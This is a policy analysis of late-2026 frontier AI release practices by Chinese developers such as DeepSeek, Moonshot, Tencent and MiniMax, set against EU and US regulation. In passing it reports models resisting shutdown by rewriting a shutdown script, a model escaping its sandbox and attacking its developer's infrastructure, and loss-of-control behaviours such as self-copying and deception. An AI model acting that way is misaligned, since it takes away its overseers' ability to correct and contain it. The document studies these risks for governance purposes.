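DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent, Alibaba and MiniMax all changed how they release their strongest models in the last quarter of 2026. Chinese filing rules did not require this, since filing applies to public services and doesn't include tests for frontier risks. Some of the changes are a small burden on the companies, while others may lose them customers.

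### The options

A developer that expects tougher rules has roughly five choices.

| Response | What the developer does | Main cost | Example from late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply early | Adopts tests and limits before any law requires them | Staff, testing and possibly a later launch | DeepSeek's risk policy |
| Hold something back | Gives the public a weaker version and chosen users the rest | Some customers prefer a stronger rival | MiniMax M4 |
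| Release in stages | Opens the hosted service first and publishes the weights later | Slower adoption by outside developers | Tencent Hy4, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Offer only a hosted service | Keeps the weights private | Loses users who want to run the model themselves | Alibaba's Qwen4-Max |
| Carry on as before | Publishes at once, without safety results | None, until an accident or a new rule | Most of the releases that SemiAnalysis counted |

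Companies can combine these. Moonshot, for instance, removed hacking material from its training data and also released its model in stages.

Carrying on as before is the easiest choice for developers for now, because enforcement in 2026 concentrated on labels. Complying early makes more sense for a company that expects a binding rule anyway. It can spread the work over several models and offer TC260 a method that already works, which may be more persuasive than objecting to a draft.

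A hosted service is the easiest kind of release for the CAC to supervise, because the provider keeps control of it. If developers move from open weights to hosted services because of safety worries, Chinese regulators will gain control over strong models without writing a new rule.

### DeepSeek's policy, step by step

On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its internal policy on large-scale risks. 程 (2026) gives the fullest account in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four areas Concordia AI had just tested for the company.

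DeepSeek's policy defines loss of control broadly. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), the term covers models copying themselves, deceiving people, seeking power, resisting changes to their goals, or creating and improving AI systems on their own.

When DeepSeek finishes a new model, its evaluators first assess what the model can do in each of the four areas, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the available protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They assess tendency separately because it can differ a good deal from ability. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the example of a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so.

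DeepSeek then decides separately on the hosted service and the weights, so a model that it approves for its website does not automatically qualify for download (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). Before publishing any weights, the company has to test the model without the service's filters, which people who download it don't get. In Concordia AI's shutdown test, the model misbehaved more than three times as often without guardrails, which suggests that this step is worthwhile.

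The results place the model in one of three tiers. DeepSeek compares it with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models that customers can use online.

| Tier | The model's ability in a given risk area | What DeepSeek needs before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A pass in the usual safety tests |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict protections, tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
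| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red-line analysis compares the risk that remains after all protections with the level that DeepSeek refuses to accept. DeepSeek refers to version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* from Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory for the red-line categories.

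According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), each risk area gets its own tier, regardless of a model's overall ranking. This is sensible because a model could be mediocre at mathematics and conversation but unusually good at planning biology experiments, and an average score would hide that.

Evaluators also record how severe and how likely each possible harm is, how uncertain they are, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions. Presumably, the marginal contribution is what the model adds to the tools an attacker already has, and the cumulative contribution is what it adds to the combined danger from many releases.

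DeepSeek does not release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It can instead pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chairperson and two vice chairpersons. The members come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The committee may invite outside experts but does not have to.

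After releasing a model, DeepSeek will follow public reports and research about it and take complaints. It can use what it learns for the next model. The policy also relies on licence terms that cover the four kinds of harm, but these will do little against criminals. ChinaTechNews also reports that DeepSeek mainly uses the standard MIT licence, which places almost no limits on use.

### How a waiting model changes tier

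The tiers are relative, so a DeepSeek model can move from one to another even if the company doesn't change it. The following invented scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well a model finds and exploits software flaws.

| Date | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | DeepSeek's waiting model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 60 | 85 | 68 | L2 |
| 1 April | 72 | 85 | 68 | L1 |

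On 1 March DeepSeek would need a red-line analysis and the committee's approval to publish the weights. If a rival published an open-weight model that scored 72 later that month, DeepSeek's model would need only the usual tests, even though its hacking ability had not changed. The top tier works the same way. A model that scored 88 would be in L3 until a closed rival reached, say, 90, and would then drop to L2.

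There is a reasonable argument for this. Once anyone can download a model that scores 72, an attacker gains little from one that scores 68, so DeepSeek would lose users without making anyone much safer. A fixed limit would also go out of date quickly or at least need constant revision.

However, the argument works only if the stronger model is safe enough to publish. Suppose the rival has no safety policy and its model is past DeepSeek's red line. A slightly weaker DeepSeek model could also be past the line, but as an L1 model it would not need the analysis meant to detect this. DeepSeek's general promise to stop any release with unacceptable risk should still apply, but the company is less likely to notice the problem if it skips the analysis. In effect, the least careful developer of a strong open-weight model sets the threshold for every developer that uses relative tiers.

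A second model can also add danger without being stronger, for example if it is cheaper to run or better at one step of an attack. The record of cumulative contributions could show this, but it is unclear how much weight the committee would give the record relative to a simple comparison of abilities.

The new policy can be mild. DeepSeek could probably have published the August version of its existing V4 Pro under it, after the usual tests. Judging by Concordia AI's results, that version would probably be in L1 for cyberattacks and biology, and perhaps for loss of control. The tests also examine a model's inclinations, such as V4 Pro's habit of rewriting the shutdown script, but the tiers do not measure them, according to Chinese press accounts.

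DeepSeek's policy is stricter for a developer that advances the open-weight frontier. The first company to publish a model with a new level of hacking ability has the greatest effect on what attackers can do, and under DeepSeek's rules that company would face at least the L2 conditions. If Moonshot and Z.ai adopted the same rules, each advance would go through a red-line analysis at whichever company made it. When only DeepSeek applies them, a rival can advance first and DeepSeek can then follow under lighter conditions.

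### Judgement inside the company

DeepSeek's experts decide whether a safety margin is large enough, and the company sets no numerical limits. It records the experts' reasoning internally but has not promised to publish the full analysis. ChinaTechNews concludes that organisations subject to the EU's AI Act may still have to run their own tests on the weights before using them for high-risk purposes.

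Without a limit fixed in advance, a developer can easily judge its safety margin "sufficient" when a rival is about to launch. Numerical limits would not fully solve this problem, because nobody can reliably convert a test score into a probability of disaster. 程 lists measuring the margin among the hard questions still facing the whole industry, and 刘 doubts whether companies will keep safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests.

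DeepSeek has some protection against this because its evaluators must be organisationally independent of the people who manage releases, according to ChinaTechNews. The committee is less independent, since it includes product and operations staff who will usually want the release to go ahead. Nothing in the published accounts indicates that its safety members can veto a release.

DeepSeek promises to publish a model card, a short public description, with every general-purpose model. In the card, DeepSeek will confirm that it has assessed the model under the policy, summarise the results, including those of outside tests, and explain its decision to publish. If DeepSeek does this each time, it will disclose far more than developers did for most of the releases in the SemiAnalysis count. Readers will learn that DeepSeek found a safety margin, but perhaps not its size.

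The internal records could matter more if the CAC asked for them. A regulator checking a decision needs evidence from when the company made it, and DeepSeek has now promised to create that evidence. For now, DeepSeek can also hire outside assessors, as it did with Concordia AI. But the first serious test of the policy will come when the committee has to consider an L2 or L3 model that the company badly wants to publish.

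### Removing attack skills

DeepSeek prefers protections that keep working after release, which favours changes to the model itself over filters around it. Three of its competitors had made such changes by mid-November, mainly by altering their training data.

| Model and launch date | What the developer removed | What it kept | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 24 October | Cyber-related data from the training text and practice environments | General coding skills | Promised by 4 November and since published |
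| Tencent Hy4, 4 November | Material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems | Finding software flaws and helping to fix them | Published on 20 November |
| Qwen4-Max, 16 November | Data meant to improve attack skills | Defensive tasks, such as finding and fixing flaws | Closed |

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while a similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5%, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If the score is a simple success rate, the safety measures doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it still succeeded about four times in five. K3.1 Pro also did better than its predecessor, so the measures slowed the rise in hacking ability but did not reverse it.

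Moonshot says it does not want to publish weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit is relative too, and it is looser than DeepSeek's L2 conditions if Moonshot counts closed models as part of the frontier. In that case, K3.1 Pro could be better at hacking than every other open-weight model and still comply, as long as some closed model was better.

Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that Tencent limited Hy4's cybersecurity training to defensive material. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site that summarised the Reuters story, adds that Tencent's security staff found no sign of a heightened risk of people using Hy4 to exploit software, and that the model could not make harmful biology experiments substantially easier.

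A model that finds a flaw so that it can be repaired has also done the first part of an attacker's work. Removing training material on how to exploit flaws makes the rest of that work harder. A determined group with enough attack data could train some of the missing skill back into an open-weight model, but that takes more effort than writing a prompt that gets past a weak safeguard, which was often all it took with GLM-5.3.

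Alibaba combined filtered data with closed weights. Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the company also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. People who have the weights can often undo this training, so it should last longer in a hosted model than in an open one.

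Alibaba probably had business as well as safety reasons for keeping the weights of Qwen4-Max closed. It sells access to the model through its own cloud, and it had also closed the top version of Qwen 3.6, probably for business reasons. It still releases some open weights, and on 4 December it opened a much smaller Qwen4 model, according to TechNode. Smaller models are usually less dangerous but also bring in less money, so either safety or business motives would lead Alibaba to open the smaller model and keep the larger one closed.

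*Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax's M4 broke modern cryptographic schemes that had passed peer review and had no publicly known breaks. M4 also found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software, escaped from a sandbox and attacked the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version and will offer them only to a small number of Chinese research institutions.

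MiniMax's approach resembles how Anthropic first handled Mythos, giving defenders access before everyone else. It lets security teams use the strongest tools, but how well it works depends on whom MiniMax chooses and how well they protect their access. Limiting the group to institutions in China also excludes foreign maintainers of the affected software, who would need to know about the flaws to fix them.

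Chinese export policy may have encouraged some of these measures. In mid-October the government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates or alters malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find vulnerabilities. A company that publishes its model weights worldwide would have good reason to keep its models outside both categories. But Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro only about a week after the proposal, far too soon for it to have filtered the data and trained the model in response. It must have expected such rules or had other reasons, such as the criticism in July of Kimi K3's weak safeguards.

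### Why GLM-5.5 is late

American restrictions caused the best-documented delay to a Chinese model in late 2026. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a flagship with three trillion parameters, in November. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), the launch may slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

The first cause was a block on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. This saves a lot of computing power. Anthropic said in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI and Anthropic have since tightened their detection and blocking, which slowed GLM-5.5 before the second restriction came in.

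Since 19 November, Chinese companies have needed an American export licence to use large computing clusters in other countries. The threshold is roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese developers had used foreign data centres to rent advanced chips they couldn't import. The rule came too late to explain much of Z.ai's failure to launch in November, but it could well make the new date harder to meet.

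In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, a quarter of the number planned for GLM-5.5. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, which leaves it with less computing power for its next models.

A delay caused by a chip shortage is a poor substitute for a safety pause. If Z.ai lacks the chips to finish training, its evaluators have no finished model to test. When the chips arrive, the company will be behind schedule and under more pressure to launch quickly.

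Chinese regulators might conclude the opposite, that developers can't handle another burden. That argument would be weak against short tests of finished models, but stronger against rules requiring a company to train a second version for comparison, as Moonshot did.

### The gap between open and closed models

Open-weight developers worry about delay because they are already behind. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. He calculated this from benchmark scores collected by the company Artificial Analysis. A year earlier, Stanford HAI had judged that Chinese models seemed to have caught up with or even passed their foreign counterparts, but it did not measure the gap in months.

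DeepSeek's researchers similarly put their lag behind the top American models at three to six months in October, according to The News International, and thought it could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation.

Open-weight models can lag by a different amount in a dangerous skill than they do in general. In October the research group Epoch AI found that these models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Filtering training data could widen that gap, and Moonshot and Tencent say they want a wider gap in this one area.

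These figures also affect how often DeepSeek's strictest tier, L3, will apply. A model reaches L3 only if it matches the leading closed models in a risk area. While open-weight developers remain half a year behind in hacking, few of their models will reach L3 in that area, and L2 will usually be the highest tier that applies. An absolute limit could still cover these models, because a model six months behind a very dangerous one may also be very dangerous.

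### The cost of a further wait

The table below estimates how much an extra period of safety testing would add to a three-month lag, assuming that closed models keep improving at the same speed and that the developer does nothing else useful while it waits.

| Extra wait before the weights come out | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| 8 days, as long as Fangcun took to test DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | About 3¼ months |
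| 16 days, the time between Hy4's launch and its weights | About 3½ months |
| 1 month | 4 months |
| 2 to 5 months, ChinaTalk's estimate for a filing | 5 to 8 months |

A wait of one or two weeks therefore does developers little harm. A review as slow as a chatbot filing could more than double the lag, and would hurt them about as much as DeepSeek's researchers feared the end of distillation would. Whether developers can cope with a new test depends much more on how long the regulator takes than on how many questions there are.

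In practice, a company should usually lose less time than this, because it can test early versions during training and prepare its product in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic said in November that they had slowed some of their training for safety reasons. If American developers do slow down, the gap between them and Chinese developers will grow more slowly or even shrink.

Releasing a model in stages makes delays even easier for developers to absorb. When Tencent launched the Hy4 service on 4 November, it promised the weights and safety documents "in the coming days" (Tencent, 2026). It published the weights 16 days later (TechNode, *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context*, 2026). In the meantime, customers could use the model, and Tencent could watch for problems while it could still fix them.

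A developer can profit from delaying the release of a model's weights, because once they are public, other cloud companies can offer the same model at a lower price. Until then, the developer is the only seller. This makes it hard to tell how much of a staged release is about safety. A good test would be whether the company ever postpones the release or changes the weights because of something it finds during the wait.

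A delay hurts a company more when its competitors don't have to wait too. If Moonshot pauses for a month and Z.ai does not, Moonshot may lose customers to a model that nobody has tested as carefully. If the CAC made both wait, neither would lose customers to the other, and the leading American closed models are not officially available in China anyway. A careful developer might therefore prefer a short mandatory test to a voluntary one, although it would still lose some business abroad.

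### Large companies and start-ups

The fees for current filings are too small to matter much to any of the nine main developers. Frontier testing would cost more, and a delay would cost even more than the testing.

Suppose, for illustration, that testing a flagship model costs 5 million yuan, and that a start-up has yearly revenue of 500 million yuan while a large internet group has 100 billion. The tests would take 1% of the start-up's revenue and 0.005% of the group's. If a one-month delay then cost the start-up 40 million yuan in sales and the group 400 million, the start-up would lose 8% of its revenue and the group 0.4%.

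Large groups have other advantages. Alibaba and Tencent can pay for a delay with income from shopping, games or advertising. They also own the clouds on which they sell their models, so a hosted-only release hurts them much less than it hurts a start-up that uses open weights to attract developers. Outside shareholders in Z.ai and MiniMax may also react badly to a missed launch if they have few other products by which to judge the company.

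But size does not predict well what companies have done so far. DeepSeek, which has no shopping or games business to support it, published the most detailed policy. Moonshot published a comparison of its model with and without filtering. Alibaba and Tencent explained less about what risks they would not accept, though Tencent paid attention to outside testing. Start-ups that depend on open weights may have more reason to write such policies, because a serious attack using one of their models could lead the government to restrict open-weight releases.

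Large companies also have more products to make compliant. The agent standard will affect a group that makes phones, runs payment services and offers several assistants more than a company with one chatbot. ByteDance's labelling cases suggest that well-known products also attract inspectors.

Regulators could reduce the burden on smaller developers without lowering the standard. They could provide shared tests, so that each company did not have to write its own, and promise an answer within a fixed number of days. They could also require the most expensive tests only for models above a certain level of ability. A threshold based on revenue would be a mistake, because a small company can publish a very dangerous model.

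## How Western requirements changed over the same years

The European Union bases its strictest duties for AI models on how much computing power went into training, so they also apply to a small company with a very powerful model. California and New York consider both computing power and revenue. The US federal government has no binding safety standards for frontier models, but in 2026 it began to seek access to models before release and once forced a company to withdraw two models.

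### Duties and enforcement in the European Union

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have had to document how they built each model, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. A developer that releases a model's weights under a free licence does not have to produce the technical documentation unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

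The Act presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan how much computation they will use in advance, so this notice can be due before training ends.

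Chinese developers have no binding duty at home to test for frontier risks, but they do in Europe if they offer a model there that is above the threshold. EU law may therefore be the first to require a Chinese company to do this testing.

The Act describes systemic risk only broadly. A code of practice from July 2025 supplies the detail, much as TC260's documents do for the Chinese chatbot measures. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

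The code requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 covers nearly the same four. Each signatory decides in advance how much of each risk it would accept, tests the model and normally reports to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model launches. It does not need the office's approval to launch.

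For the first year, nobody could fine a developer for ignoring these duties. DLA Piper (2025) said that the enforcement powers and the penalties for general-purpose models would both start on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now request documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

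Before August, the Commission depended on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. On 1 June it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). In August it gained the power to demand such access, at least for models on the European market.

### The amendment of June 2026

The Act also has rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. These rules were due to start in August 2026, but on 29 June the Council of the EU gave final approval to a delay, as CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) reports. The new dates below come from SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

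| Rule | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement against general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, new systems | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| The same marks, systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
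| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment therefore did not delay the part of the Act that deals with frontier risks. It mainly helped companies that use AI in sensitive decisions or build it into products such as medical devices.

European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards in time, and many national authorities were not ready either. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that legislators thought this had made compliance more burdensome than they had expected.

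China had the same problem with companion chatbots but let its measures take effect before the standard was ready. That protects users sooner but leaves companies unsure how to comply. Europe's delay reduces that uncertainty, but job and loan applicants go without the new protections for another 16 months. Because the CAC has so much discretion, it can probably tolerate vague duties more easily than European officials, who have to defend a fine in court.

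### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and most of its duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

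Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law protects employees who report dangers.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A large developer can incur it by breaking its own framework, even where the law sets no limit. China's Standardization Law similarly makes firms liable if they fall short of a standard they said they would follow. Under both laws, a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

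New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, and its law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

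FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that both laws cover deceptive models. A developer may have to report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls. California's law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. A result such as DeepSeek V4 Pro's rewritten shutdown scripts would not trigger a report by itself, though the same behaviour in ordinary use might.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California implements SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. One reason is that anyone, including the CAC, can read a framework published for California.

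### Washington drops early notice, then asks for early access

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to tell the government about current and planned training runs and to share their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. For more than a year afterwards, his administration mostly treated AI safety rules as an obstacle and tried to override state AI laws.

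Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 changed this. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift, most visible among senior Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing the national security risks. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, assess early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

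Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that extended this approach. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials develop classified tests of a model's cyber abilities and decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* reports that earlier plans provided for 90 days.

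The order is voluntary and states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing, but this limits only what officials can do under that section. On 12 June the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice. Mondaq had already warned that developers might find it hard to refuse, because they would risk national security scrutiny and damage to their reputation.

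Chinese developers can read the test they have to pass, but the American tests are classified, and the White House also kept the framework for the reviews confidential. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked Trump to publish the framework. Keeping hacking tests secret makes sense because developers could train their models to do well on them, but that doesn't justify hiding the rules on who gets access to a model and what happens if the government objects.

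### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team and an outside auditor each check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent models from breaking into systems, which several signatories' models had already done.

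Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the day's message to the companies was to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would set up the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

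Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no set date to finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, before anyone had examined a model. The auditor would also have little to check at first, because the minimum standards are due a month later and are internal to the companies.

Two weeks before the accord, a coalition argued that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. In a letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), the coalition asked for mandatory, independent audits and government-written standards.

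### Three bills before Congress

Three bills would go further, but none is law. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the first, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, as Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains. Trahan's revised bill would no longer override stronger state laws, but Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

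*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals. Each of the three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before every release of an advanced model |
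| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for a model's unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow |

The MONITOR Act is closest to the Chinese filing procedure because a developer would have to wait for permission. The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier in a model's life than any current Chinese rule, since the government would test models before companies used them internally. It could also require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would let the government ban fully automated AI development. TC260 warned about self-improving models in September but proposed nothing comparable.

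The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill that would set minimum requirements, which states could exceed, and provide for civil penalties and emergency powers. Most of its other measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would not apply until the summer of 2028, around the time China's agent standard might take effect.

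### Companies revise their own promises

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics cited that decision in a statement against the company that November, The Next Web reported. SB 53 would not have prevented the change, because it lets a company revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains why.

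By the autumn companies were moving in the other direction. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can redact parts of their reports but can't veto them. In November OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors, and both companies said they had slowed some of their training for safety reasons. These steps go well beyond what any law required. DeepSeek's outside test was also voluntary, but Concordia AI assessed a finished model and did not get this kind of access to the company.

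A company's voluntary practices can differ from the legal requirements it favors. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it could make it harder to block a dangerous release than it is now. Chinese companies also bargain over drafts, though usually with less publicity.

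### China, the EU and the US on five measures

The table covers rules and commitments in place in early December 2026, and leaves out bills and unfinished standards.

| Measure | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding measures; recommended standards that serve as an entry test; mandatory labels | Binding law; voluntary code | Binding state laws; voluntary federal order and accord |
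| Scope | Public services that could shape opinion; companion chatbots; AI-generated content | All general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | State laws: mainly developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Depth of testing | Detailed tests of content; none for frontier risks | Tests for frontier risks, largely by methods the developer chooses | California: developers publish their own methods. Federal: classified cyber tests |
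| Enforcement | Filing since 2023; labelling cases in 2026 | Fines possible since August 2026 | California: penalties since January 2026. Federal: one forced withdrawal |
| Earliest duty | Recommended data records during collection; binding assessment before launch | Notice when a model reaches the compute threshold, or will | California: a published framework. Federal: voluntary access up to 30 days before release |

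The EU's requirements for general-purpose models have the most legal force. A developer that ignores the code of practice must still comply with the AI Act, whereas China's detailed chatbot tests are formally voluntary. Legal force varies most in the United States, where a company can face a binding duty in California and only a voluntary request from the White House about the same model.

Chinese rules focus on the service and its effect on the public, European rules on the model, and the American state laws on the developer. This difference matters most for models that a company uses only in its own research, because if AI starts to improve itself, it will probably do so inside a company first. The Chinese generative AI measures exempt these models, while California requires large developers to report on their risks.

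Chinese testing is the most precise, with fixed sample sizes and pass marks. This makes its results easier to check, though not more important. The European code covers more dangerous abilities but leaves the developer far more choice over how to measure them.

Maximum fines differ widely, but some governments can also block products. A company with yearly revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to about $600 million in Europe. In California, the maximum would be $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of its revenue. China's highest fine under the companion measures is smaller still, at 200,000 yuan. But the CAC can also keep a product off the market, and the US government used a similar power against Anthropic without fining it.

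The EU also has the earliest binding duty to contact a regulator during a model's development. China's training-data standard applies at an earlier stage but is only recommended. The American accord covers monitoring during training but is also not legally binding. Biden's order had required notice of planned training, so US requirements are weaker on this measure than they were in 2024.

### Is China stricter because it tests before release?

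This claim is right about the procedure. A Chinese chatbot provider must file before launch and may wait months. A European developer can launch without approval, and the American order allows for only 30 days of early access.

The Chinese tests mainly check for prohibited content, so a model that answers political questions exactly as the CAC would like could pass them all even if it could carry out a complete cyberattack without help. If the model was above the European threshold, its developer would have to look for this ability and reduce the risk, and the AI Office could order further changes. A large developer in California would have to disclose how it had assessed the model and follow its own framework, which might still allow the release. US federal officials would probably find the problem if the developer gave them access.

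By contrast, a weak model that freely discussed the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown could not legally launch as a public service in China, but it would easily satisfy the Western rules described here. China is therefore stricter about political content and makes companies wait longer to launch, but it is more lenient about abilities that could cause a catastrophe.

Nor does filing stop a developer from publishing a dangerous open-weight model abroad while its application for a Chinese chatbot is still waiting.

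### Is the West stricter because it covers frontier risks?

On paper, the EU is stricter than China because it legally requires developers to test the most powerful models for these risks, and China does not. However, the Commission has been able to enforce that requirement for only four months, and developers set their own limits on how much risk they will accept.

The claim is only partly true for California. SB 53 explicitly covers loss of control, but it mainly requires a company to describe its precautions and follow them, so a company with weak precautions can comply by describing them honestly. Publishing the frameworks may still help, because customers, insurers and journalists can compare them, while Chinese filings give them almost nothing to compare.

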